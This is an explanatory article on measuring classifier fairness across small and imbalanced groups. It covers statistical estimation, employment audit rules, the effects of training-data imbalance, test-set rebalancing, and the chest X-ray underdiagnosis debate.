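true variance between groups / (true variance between groups + group's sampling variance)

Suppose the true standard deviation between groups is 5 points, average accuracy is 80%, and one group has an observed accuracy of 60%. With the sampling variance from the earlier example, the group's own rate gets a weight of 0.44 if it has 50 people, and its estimated accuracy is 71%. If it has 500 people, the weight is 0.89 and the estimate is 62%.

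These models assume that the groups' true rates come from a common distribution, so a small group that the classifier really does fail will look less unusual than it is. The variance of the true rates is also uncertain. If its corrected estimate is zero, the simple version puts no weight on any group's own rate and gives all groups the same estimate. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models of this kind may be more accurate than raw rates, but prefer confidence intervals for judging fairness.

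Structured regression instead uses the characteristics that define the groups. Its simplest form estimates an effect for each characteristic and adds the effects together. If accuracy is 10 points lower for women and 5 points lower for people over 60, the model predicts accuracy 15 points lower for older women, even if the data contain few of them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found this type of method considerably more accurate than calculating each group's performance separately, especially for small groups. The tests used two public datasets and several partly simulated ones.

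Adding separate effects misses a problem that affects only a combination of groups, such as a classifier that works for women and for older people but fails for older women. A tester can add a term for the combination, but must estimate it mainly from the few older women in the data. The 2024 study uses goodness-of-fit tests to check which terms are necessary. These tests have little power for rare combinations, so a simple model may seem to fit only because there is too little data to show that it doesn't.

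### Flagging groups without too many false alarms

Testers often want both a summary and a list of groups that need attention. If a model treats 100 groups equally well and a tester checks each one with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester will flag about five by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged groups that are false alarms. It uses each group's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were acceptable. With 100 groups and a target of 5%, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0005, the second with 0.001, and so on. The tester then flags the last group whose p-value is no larger than its limit, along with every group before it.

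Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that a version with bootstrap p-values controls false discoveries if the groups do not overlap or the measured result is binary, such as right or wrong. When there are too many groups to list, they recommend searching for suspicious groups in one part of the data and testing them in another. Their guarantee is for large samples, so it offers little assurance for groups of ten.

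Protection against false alarms makes real problems harder to find. In the example of 100 groups of 50, a single unusual group would need an accuracy roughly 19 points below average for the procedure to flag it. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* measured this loss of power with 1,000 simulated people in 26 groups, about 38 in each. When every group's gap exceeded the allowed limit by 0.2 standard deviations of an individual's result, a strict test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure detected only 12% of these gaps, compared with 91% when the excess was 0.5 standard deviations.

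A more sensitive test detected 46% of the groups that exceeded the limit by the smaller amount. But when every group was exactly at the limit, it falsely flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the strict test. The sensitive test could still help choose groups for further study, as long as nobody treats its flags as findings of unfairness.

In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) issue a "certificate of fairness" when their test finds no significant difference, a result that is easiest to get when the groups are tiny.

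Himmelreich and colleagues show how much depends on who has the burden of proof. They ask what minimum accuracy a model reaches in every group. An optimistic tester accepts the highest minimum that the data do not rule out, and a pessimistic tester accepts only what the data support for every group:

optimistic minimum = lowest value across groups of accuracy + 1.64 × standard error

pessimistic minimum = lowest value across groups of accuracy − 1.64 × standard error

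For the 100 groups with a true accuracy of 80%, the worst observed accuracy would be about 66%, the optimistic minimum about 77% and the pessimistic minimum about 55%. More data usually raises the pessimistic minimum, which gives developers a reason to collect it. More data can lower the optimistic minimum by revealing a problem, although in experiments on public datasets it mostly raised it.

Because these formulas use the Wald interval, even the pessimistic tester would assign 100% accuracy to a one-person group if the model is right about that person.

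Collecting more data is the only remedy that adds information about the small groups. It reduces the excess in the variance fastest when the new people come from the smallest groups. At 80% accuracy, ten more people halve the sampling variance in a group of ten, from 0.016 to 0.008, but hardly change it in a group of 1,000. Collecting the data can be expensive because testers must establish each person's true outcome as well as their group. Himmelreich and colleagues caution that privacy may be a good reason not to collect such data.

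### How employment rules treat small groups

American employers have long used the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. A rate less than 80% of the highest generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978.

Small groups often fail this test by chance. Suppose an employer selects 20% of a very large group, and a smaller group has the same true selection rate. The smaller group's observed rate will fall below 16% in 38% of samples if it has ten applicants, in 13% if it has 100, and in fewer than 0.1% if it has 1,000.

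Under Section 4D of the guidelines, a difference larger than the four-fifths ratio allows may not count as adverse impact if it involves small numbers and is not statistically significant. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider results over a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A smaller difference can also count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The four-fifths ratio is therefore a starting point for an investigation, and software that treats it as a pass mark omits the guidelines' provisions for small groups.

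The guidelines' future is in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that their framework for adverse impact was inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also plans to rescind its interpretive rules on the subject. The National Law Review reported that the agency's July 2026 agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The law firm Ogletree Deakins stressed that the agenda was a statement of intent and did not change existing law.

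A separate New York City rule requires employers to publish annual bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* lists it as enacted on 5 July 2023. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing a category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that they do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

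NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lets an independent auditor leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This can prevent a tiny group from distorting every impact ratio. If six of ten applicants in a tiny category are selected and the large categories all have selection rates of 40%, the large categories' impact ratios are 0.67 with the tiny category included and 1 without it.

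But the 2% threshold is a share of all applicants, while the precision of an estimate depends on the number of people in the category. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a category with 1,900 people, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate. In an audit of 500, a category with ten people would have to stay in. A minimum number of applicants per category would match the statistical problem better.

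According to the National Law Review, the city's rule requires auditors who leave out a category to publish their justification, the number of applicants in the category and its selection or scoring rate. When the audit reports selection rates, a reader can use these figures to calculate the missing impact ratio and a confidence interval for the category's selection rate.

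## What does imbalance in the training data do to each group's results?

A group that is small in the training data may get a worse classifier, in addition to being hard to measure if it is also small in the test data. Its members have little influence on the rule that training produces, and their few records give only a rough estimate of their risks.

### Conflicting patterns and noisy estimates

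Suppose a hospital trains a model on 950 members of group A and 50 members of group B. Half of each group has a certain symptom. Among people with the symptom, 20% in group A and 80% in group B have the outcome. Nobody without the symptom has the outcome, so the base rates are 10% and 40%, as before.

Most training methods look for the scores with the lowest average error over all records. If the model can't use group membership, everyone with the symptom gets the same score, and the best choice is their average risk:

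0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%

The score of 23% is almost right for A but 57 points too low for B. If each group supplied half of the records, the score would be 50%, 30 points too high for A and too low for B by the same amount.

When the model can use group membership, the conflict disappears, but the estimate for B is then based on only 25 people with the symptom. Its standard error is 8 percentage points, compared with 2 points for A.

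Group share matters much less if the symptom carries the same risk in both groups, since A's records are then as useful for B as B's own. It also matters less when data are plentiful and the model can tell the groups apart, because 5% of a million records is still 50,000 people. A group can get worse results for reasons unrelated to its share, for example if the recorded features predict its members' risks less well.

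### Chest X-rays of men and women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of group share directly in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases and trained networks on images of men only, women only, or a mixture. Each sex had the same number of images per disease, so different base rates could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

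Networks trained on only one sex had a lower AUROC on the other. When one sex supplied 25% of the training images, its average AUROC was still significantly lower than when each sex supplied half. But training on equal shares did not give significantly worse results for either sex than training on that sex alone, even though it used only half as many images of that sex. Images of the other sex apparently compensated for most of this reduction. The same tendency appeared in a second X-ray collection and with two other network designs.

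Researchers disagree about how much of the performance gap between sexes in ordinary X-ray models comes from each sex's share of the training data. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can obscure part of the lungs even for human radiologists. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, examined whether this explains the gap. They concluded that the main causes were peculiarities of the datasets, and found that imbalance was not the only cause.

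*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models were more likely to miss a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition. Such a model could work worse for one sex simply because fewer patients of that sex had already received a drain.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women on CheXpert, where about two-thirds of the images are of men. The paper links the gap to the make-up of the training data, but this is only a correlation, and any of the other causes could produce the same gap.

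*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested up to 117 models on each of five X-ray collections. In four collections, no model had a significant sex difference in AUROC, and in the fifth, 8 of 54 did. The false positive rate at a shared threshold differed significantly by sex much more often, in 55 of 117 models on CheXpert and 93 of 117 on another collection. A study of group share can therefore miss large gaps if it measures only AUROC. The AUROC result doesn't contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, because ordinary collections are much less imbalanced than their extreme cases. Women supply 44% of the images in their main dataset, for example.

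Changing the training group can also move sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the impact of sex bias on AI models in musculoskeletal ultrasound*, models trained only on women's knee scans had higher sensitivity than models trained only on men's, but their specificity fell on images of men.

### A sex gap that followed group share and an age gap that did not

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise malignant skin lesions with seven ratios of men to women, from all male to all female. Each training set had about 3,500 images, and the test sets were evenly balanced. When at least 95% of the training images came from men, the standard network had a clearly higher AUROC for men. When the shares were equal or women were the majority, it did about equally well for both. It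 had a higher AUROC for women only when it was trained on women alone, and that gap was smaller than the one in favour of men.

For age, by contrast, patients aged 50 or under had the highest AUROC whether they made up 35%, 20% or 5% of the training data, and performance mostly declined with age. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and pigment changes make lesions harder to recognise on older skin. If so, collecting more images of older patients would not close the gap.

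The experiment had only five repetitions per ratio and no significance tests. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their sex results with an earlier study by Sies and colleagues that found no significant sex gap in a commercial skin-cancer network, despite mostly male training data. That network was trained on more than 150,000 images, which may have included enough from female patients to prevent a gap.

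*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* also reports a small effect, though its models estimate what is normal in brain scans rather than classify people. When one sex outnumbered the other ten to one in the training data, the average error rose slightly, and people of the more common sex tended to have smaller errors.

### How error falls with a group's own data and with everyone's

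Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's error with a formula that has three parts:

error in group ≈ σ² / (records from the group)^p + τ² / (all records)^q + δ

The first part is what the model must learn from the group's own records, and the second is what it can learn from any group's records. δ remains no matter how much data is added. The other constants are specific to each problem. Group share doesn't matter if σ is zero, and other groups' records don't help if τ is zero.

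Fitting the formula to five datasets gave very different results. For photographs of animals and vehicles, a group's error depended almost entirely on the number of training images from that group. For book reviews, online courses and census incomes, the total number of training examples mattered more. For skin lesions, the error for patients aged 55 or over depended on the number of images from their own group, while younger patients also benefited from images of older patients. These fits are rough descriptions, since quite different constants can produce nearly the same curve.

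The formula also gives the training shares that minimise error over the whole population. If p, q and σ are the same for every group, each group's best share is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 1, group B should supply about 19% of the training data, although it makes up only 5% of the population. Even a developer who cares only about overall error would want extra records from B, because the first records from a group reduce error the most. In the real datasets, however, p differed between groups.

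When Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data, overall error hardly changed over a wide middle range, but the error within each group could change considerably. Developers can therefore often reduce the worse-off group's error with little increase in overall error. Finding the best shares in advance is harder. In one test, the researchers used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to estimate the best shares for a larger collection. The resulting shares reduced the worst group's error on average, but across ten pilot samples the recommended share for one group in a collection of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%.

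### When balancing the groups changes little

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on a general sample and trained them further on 11 mixtures of the same total size. One group's share ranged from 0% to 100% across the mixtures, in steps of ten points. Accuracy did not change for some groups. For others, a line fitted to the accuracy results rose by as much as 14 points over the full range.

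How differently the model represented the groups internally helped predict which groups would benefit. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers before it calculates a score. If people with the same outcome have similar lists in both groups, the network can apply what it learns from one group to the other. Three common explanations did not predict which groups would benefit: a small share of the original training data, poor initial performance, and an uneven split between outcomes.

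Alloula and colleagues support this with a bound for two models that use the same internal representation but different group shares in their final training:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Here ε measures how different the two groups' representations are among people with the same outcome, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. The bound holds for balanced accuracy. For ordinary accuracy, which depends on the base rate, it also requires equal base rates.

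Alloula and colleagues found that balancing the training data by sex or race had little effect in two large chest X-ray models, but balancing by the type or angle of the X-ray raised average group accuracy by two or three points. This limits the conclusion of Larrazabal and colleagues but doesn't overturn it, because Alloula and colleagues mostly retrained only the last step of each network. When they trained whole networks, the effects of group share were up to ten times as large.

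Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the effect of adding another hospital's records to a hospital's training data. For each of 12 American hospitals, they started with 1,000 of its intensive-care patients and added 1,000 from elsewhere. Accuracy for a racial group did not reliably improve when the group's share of the training data rose, when its number of patients rose, or when the added patients resembled the hospital's own. But each test set had only 400 patients, and at one hospital about seven of them would have been Black, so noise could easily have hidden a real relationship.

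Changes in accuracy did track the difference between the share of a group that the model flagged and the group's base rate. This is partly arithmetic, because that difference equals the gap between false positives and false negatives divided by the group's size, so it can never exceed the group's error rate.

Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models on 200 held-out patients. With the worst choice of added data, recalibration turned a 3.4-point loss in accuracy for white patients into a 1.2-point gain, but it increased the loss for patients in the "Other" category from 3.4 to 13.0 points. A correction fitted to a pooled sample can evidently reduce accuracy for groups that make up little of that sample.

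### Too few records or too few from one group

A training set can be small overall, or it can contain too few people from one group. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, separate the two effects:

sample-size bias = gap after training on a small sample − gap after training on the largest sample available

underrepresentation bias = gap after training with skewed group shares − gap after training with the population's shares

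Both definitions concern the training data, unlike the "sample-size-induced bias" of Briscoe and colleagues, which comes from small test groups. To measure the two biases, Zhioua and colleagues trained 30 models at each sample size or group share and tested them on data that represented the population.

They also altered census data so that 90% of men and 10% of women had the positive outcome. The gaps between men and women in sensitivity and false positive rate were then up to 38 points smaller for models trained on small samples than for models trained on large ones. With equal base rates, sample size had almost no effect on the gaps. Unequal group sizes also reduced the gaps when base rates were very different, but increased them when base rates were similar.

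This is probably because a model needs enough records of both men and women to learn how much their base rates differ. With few records, it relied less on sex, so its scores for men and women were more alike. A developer who tests a small pilot model could therefore find a modest gap, then a much larger one after training on the full data.

Zhioua and colleagues say that small training sets make measured discrimination too low. The gap does grow with more training data, but with base rates this different, even correct scores would give unequal error rates, so part of the increase may come from better predictions.

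Their advice to use gaps in AUROC or accuracy, which changed less, also needs care. In the altered data, a model that flagged every man and no woman would classify 90% of each sex correctly. Its accuracy gap would be zero, although its sensitivity would be 100% for men and 0% for women.

Small training sets also make the gaps between groups vary more from one model to the next. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) trained 200 models to predict people's occupations from biographies, 50 at each of four sample sizes. With 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, the sensitivity gap for surgeons usually favoured men but sometimes favoured women. Part of this variation was measurement error, because the test sets shrank too. The smallest contained about 41 people whom the model labelled as surgeons.

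### What the remedies do to errors and scores

The table shows the results of applying several remedies to the symptom example, where the true risk given the symptom is 20% in A and 80% in B. The calculations leave out sampling noise and use a threshold of 30%. Each cell gives the value for A, then B.

| Training method | Score with symptom | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as collected, without group membership | 23%, 23% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
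| Groups weighted equally, without group membership | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 56%, 83% |
| Worst-group training, without group membership | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 56%, 83% |
| Separate models | 20%, 80% | 0%, 100% | 100%, 83% |
| Reweighing, with group membership | 23%, 44% | 0%, 100% | 100%, 83% |
| Separate models, outcome balanced in each | 69%, 86% | 100%, 100% | 56%, 83% |

To weight the groups equally, a developer can copy B's records, discard some of A's, or count each of B's records 19 times in the average error. This moves the model's compromise between the groups toward B, but it adds no information about B and makes training less stable. When 50 of 1,000 records have a weight of 19 and the rest have a weight of 1, the weighted average is only about as precise as an average over 190 equally weighted records.

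Rolf and colleagues found that weighting or resampling helped most when one group was very small, and much less once each group had a good share of the training data. Weighting had little effect on the census and online-course data and increased the error on book reviews. In *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*, training on equal numbers of women and men raised AUROC in one comparison from 0.83 to 0.90 for women and from 0.76 to 0.78 for men. But the researchers also chose men whose aneurysms matched the women's in size, so the equal numbers may not explain all of the improvement.

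Worst-group training minimises the error of whichever group has the highest average error. On the image datasets of Rolf and colleagues, it reduced group errors more than resampling did. It is less suitable when a group's error is high because its outcomes are unpredictable. The method then keeps giving that group more weight, to the detriment of the others, even though the extra weight can't reduce its error.

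Training a separate model for each group avoids the conflict and allows each model to be calibrated for its group, but neither model can learn from the other group's records. This approach is suitable when the groups have different patterns and each has enough data.

Reweighing gives each record a weight that makes the outcome equally common in every group. In group B, each person with the outcome counts 0.29 times and each person without it counts 1.48 times. Zhioua and colleagues found that reweighing brought gaps close to zero, provided the training set was large. However, as the table shows, B's score falls from 80% to 44%, which no longer matches its members' risk. A method that builds fairness constraints into training worked less well when the shares were skewed, and it widened the gaps when one group was extremely rare.

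Raumanns and colleagues tried to remove information about sex from the network's internal representation. This reduced the sex gap when most of the training images came from women, but was less effective otherwise.

### Balancing the outcome inflates scores

Developers often balance training data by outcome instead of by group, using equal numbers of people with and without a rare outcome. This doesn't always improve how well the model ranks people by risk. *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet* (2025) found that oversampling rare diseases and related adjustments slightly improved results for those diseases but significantly lowered the average AUROC.

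Balancing also makes the scores too high, because they describe an artificial population where half the people have the outcome. The correction uses odds:

corrected odds = model's odds × (true base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

As in the odds formula for PPV, a person's odds of the outcome are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in their record. If a developer copies or discards records at random among people with the same outcome, this changes the base rate but not the strength of the evidence.

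In group A, balanced training gives people with the symptom a score of 69%, or odds of 2.25. The true base-rate odds are 1/9 and the training odds are 1, so the corrected odds are 2.25 × 1/9 = 0.25, which matches the true risk of 20%.

The correction has to match the way the developer balanced the data. If the developer balanced each group separately, the factor is 1/9 for A and 2/3 for B, which lowers B's score from 86% to 80%. Using the overall base rate of 11.5% for both groups would instead lower it to 44%. If the developer balanced the whole dataset without regard to group, the same factor is correct for both groups.

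Balancing each group separately without any correction also creates a double standard. A score of 50% then corresponds to a true risk of 10% in A and 40% in B, so a threshold of 50% would flag members of A at a much lower risk than members of B.

None of this shows up in AUROC, because the correction doesn't change the order of scores within a group. Raumanns and colleagues, for example, trained on equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, but only 20% of the lesions in their cleaned archive were malignant. If a model is well calibrated on the balanced data, a score of 50% would mean a risk of about 20% in that archive.

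The same problem affects a remedy that Zhioua and colleagues recommend. In Dutch census data, adding randomly chosen women to a mostly male training set widened most gaps, while adding only women with the positive outcome narrowed them. But adding only those women raises women's base rate in the training data, so their scores would need a separate correction, which could bring back some of the gap.

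## What happens when the test data do not match the population?

Rebalancing the test data can change the measures that testers compute for a model but, unlike rebalancing the training data, does not change the model itself. Which measures change depends on how the testers chose the records.

### Three test designs

A representative test set is a random sample from the population on which the classifier will be used. Apart from sampling error, every measure computed from it is valid for that population. Its drawback is that it contains few people from a small group. In the running example, group B has 500 of the 10,000 people.

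A test set balanced by group has equal numbers of people chosen at random from each group. Measures within each group remain valid, because the chosen members of B are still typical of B. Using 5,000 people from each group would keep the total at 10,000 but narrow the 95% interval for the gap in sensitivity from about ±6 points to ±4. But pooled figures would describe a population in which half the people belong to B, so pooled PPV would be 73% instead of the true 51%.

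A test set balanced by outcome has equal numbers of people with and without the outcome. This helps when the outcome is rare, because a random sample would contain few people from whom to estimate sensitivity. Each group's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC remain valid, as long as selection is random among members of the group with the same outcome. Measures that depend on the base rate do not. If testers take 250 people with the outcome and 250 without it from each group, the example classifier gives these results:

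| Measure | Balanced test, A and B | In use, A | In use, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| PPV | 89% | 47% | 84% |
| NPV | 82% | 98% | 87% |
| Selection rate | 45% | 17% | 38% |

In use, PPV differs by 37 points between the groups, and more than half of the flagged members of A do not have the outcome. The balanced test does not show this gap, so a flag seems equally reliable in both groups.

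Balancing the test set by outcome also changes calibration, because it multiplies the odds of the outcome at every score by a constant, 9 in A and 1.5 in B. If the scores are perfectly calibrated in the population, then among people in the test set with a score of 30%, 79% of those in A and 39% of those in B would have the outcome. A tester would think the scores were far too low, especially for A. The calibration slope would still be 1, and the whole error would appear in the intercept.

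Balancing the dataset as a whole distorts the results differently. If testers took all 1,150 people with the outcome and a random 1,150 of the 8,850 without it, the base rates would be 46% in A and 84% in B, and PPV would be 87% and 98%. The sample would also include only about 39 people from B without the outcome, which is too few to estimate specificity precisely for that group.

### Recovering the population's values

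A tester who knows the true base rates can calculate PPV and accuracy from the sensitivity and specificity measured in the balanced test:

PPV in A = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

accuracy in A = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 89%

The same formulas give 84% and 86% in B.

Weighting gives the same results. Each record gets a weight equal to its category's share of the population divided by that category's share of the test data:

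| Category | Share of population | Share of test data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the outcome | 9.5% | 25% | 0.38 |
| A, without it | 85.5% | 25% | 3.42 |
| B, with the outcome | 2% | 25% | 0.08 |
| B, without it | 3% | 25% | 0.12 |

The balanced test has 200 true positives and 25 false positives in each group. In A, these have total weights of 76 and 85.5, which gives a PPV of 76/161.5, or 47%. In B, the totals are 16 and 3, which gives 84%. Adding the weighted totals from both groups gives the correct pooled PPV of 51%. The same weights also work for calibration curves and AUPRC, which a tester cannot calculate from one sensitivity and one specificity.

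The base rates have to come from outside the balanced test, and errors in them change the estimated PPV. If A's true base rate were 5% instead of 10%, its PPV would be only 30%. Sampling error in the test also makes the PPV uncertain. With 250 people in A without the outcome, the interval for specificity is 90% ± 3.7 points, which alone allows a PPV from about 39% to 59%.

### Selection by features and outcome together

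Both corrections assume that people in the test set are typical of everyone in their group with the same outcome. Suppose that, of the 200 people in B with the outcome, 100 have a severe form and 100 have a mild form. The classifier finds 95% of the severe cases and 65% of the mild ones, so its overall sensitivity is 80%. If a test set includes all 100 severe cases but only 20 of the mild ones, measured sensitivity is 90%. Correcting the base rate does not fix this error, because the error is in the sensitivity. If the test set also excludes healthy people with confusing symptoms, measured specificity will be too high as well, and AUROC and PPV will also be wrong.

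Hospitals unintentionally select patients in this way. *CheXclusion* (2020), a study of chest X-ray models, notes that one of its three public collections came from an emergency department and another from a hospital that treats more complicated cases. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that even large, carefully curated X-ray collections have recognisable biases of their own.

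If the test data include severity, weighting can correct the estimate. Severe cases are half of B's cases in the population but 100 of the 120 in the test set, so each gets a weight of 0.6, and each mild case gets a weight of 3. The weighted sensitivity is (95 × 0.6 + 13 × 3) / 120, or 80%.

De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, developed a method for cases where nobody has recorded the relevant subtypes. It needs a labelled dataset, which may be unrepresentative, and a representative dataset without labels. For instance, a bank knows the features of every loan applicant but learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them.

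The method assumes that people with the outcome fall into several overlapping clusters, and that people without it do too. Each cluster has the same distribution of features everywhere, but the proportions of the clusters can differ between groups and between the two datasets. An algorithm estimates the clusters and their proportions from both datasets together. Each labelled person then gets this weight:

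weight = frequency of their features in the population / frequency of their features in the labelled data

Both frequencies are calculated among people with the same outcome, and the population frequency is also specific to the group. The weighted share of people flagged is the group's sensitivity when calculated among people with a positive outcome, and its false positive rate when calculated among those with a negative outcome. The algorithm also estimates each group's base rate, which is combined with these two rates to calculate PPV.

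One version weights only the group's own labelled records. Another weights everyone's records to resemble the group, so it works even if the labelled data don't say who belongs to which group, and it gives steadier estimates when the group is small.

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets of 25,000 records, of which 50% or 10% had labels. With the most severe selection, uncorrected estimates of the gaps in sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV were off by as much as 25 to 40 percentage points on average. The error of the corrected estimates was far smaller and grew only slightly as selection became more severe. However, the conditions were favourable, because the simulated data did consist of such clusters and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number. If selection changes the features within a cluster, the correction can fail, and researchers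 could not detect this from the labelled data alone.

The researchers then applied the method to MutPred2, a program that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. They could not make an ordinary comparison because the labelled variants often lack information about patients' ancestry. For unlabelled data, they used 851,704 variants, each found in only one ancestral population. They compared European variants with those of four other populations on three measures at three thresholds. All 36 gaps were below 2.1 points, though 15 were statistically significant. The largest gap in sensitivity was between European variants (56.6%) and African or African American variants (55.5%). The estimates suggest little unfairness, but nobody knows the true values for these variants, and the comparison excluded all variants found in more than one population.

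### The underdiagnosis dispute

A dispute over chest X-rays shows how hard it can be to tell a biased model from an unrepresentative test set. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public collections totalling 707,626 images. The networks predicted various diseases and a "no finding" label, which means that the X-ray shows none of them. The researchers defined underdiagnosis as the false positive rate for "no finding", which is the share of ill patients whom the network calls healthy.

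In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the networks called ill patients healthy at a higher rate if they were women, under 20, Black or Hispanic, or had Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for combinations of these groups. The networks also tended to call few healthy members of these groups ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks selectively underdiagnosed these patients, since random errors would have raised both error rates.

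The pattern differed in the collection from the National Institutes of Health, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although the test data included very few patients over 80. The pattern also depended on the measure. Among patients the network labeled healthy, the proportion who were actually ill was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. The paper attributes this to base rates, since illness is far less common among the young.

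Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that such gaps could arise because the groups are made up differently. In CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, 7% to 9% of images of women over 40 had the "no finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. With one threshold for everybody, groups that differ this much in age and disease will generally have different error rates.

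Suppose a network classifies 30% of ill patients under 40 as healthy, but only 15% of older ill patients, regardless of race. A racial group in which half of the ill patients are under 40 would have an underdiagnosis rate of 22.5%, while a group in which a fifth are under 40 would have a rate of 18%.

Their other objection concerned the labels, which a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. The program agreed only moderately with expert labels for "no finding" (an F1 of 0.76). If doctors had overlooked disease more often in some groups, the test labels would contain the same mistakes as the training labels, and a network would score better by copying those mistakes than by finding the disease. This is a good reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't explain the observed pattern. Finding disease in patients labeled "no finding" would raise their group's false negative rate for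 "no finding", whereas the groups in question had high false positive rates.

In another reply, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) also called for adjusting for other differences between patients. The 2021 paper had already argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease is less common in one group, because a patient wrongly declared healthy may miss treatment whatever the statistical cause. Bernhardt and colleagues suggested only that this experiment could not settle whether the networks were fair.

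In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the objection about group make-up. They resampled the original test sets, choosing some images more than once, so that the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and the same disease rates. This is a form of weighting. The table gives the false positive rate for "no finding" before and after resampling, with the threshold set so that the overall rate is 20%.

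| Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |

The gap disappeared in CheXpert and shrank to about one percentage point between Black and white patients in MIMIC-CXR. Age was probably the main reason, since Black patients were several years younger on average. Changing only a group's size or disease rate should not alter its false positive rate at a given threshold. But the researchers made all three adjustments at once, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

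The original gap still matters to patients. The resampled figures compare Black and white patients of similar ages. But if the Boston hospital's future patients resemble its past ones, the original test set is the representative one, and the network would still classify 25% of ill Black patients as healthy, compared with 19% of ill white patients.

Resampling also left a gap in sensitivity for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Sensitivity was 72% for Black patients and 78% for white patients in CheXpert, and 80% and 85% in MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting this condition in Black patients. The CheXpert results support this conclusion, since AUROC was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients. But in MIMIC-CXR, AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients, so the sensitivity gap there may have more to do with the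 threshold.

Swapping the models between the two collections made little difference. Black patients' false positive rate for "no finding" was still 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, which suggests the cause lay in the test data. But labeling mistakes common to both collections could have the same effect, and resampling cannot remove them.

Some researchers suspected that the networks recognised patients' race and used it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models' internal representations contain considerable information about age, race and sex. Glocker and colleagues had found that the presence of such information is weak evidence that a model uses it, because features from a network trained only on everyday photographs predicted race from X-rays equally well. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient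 Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, examine the same distinction between containing information and using it in newer models.

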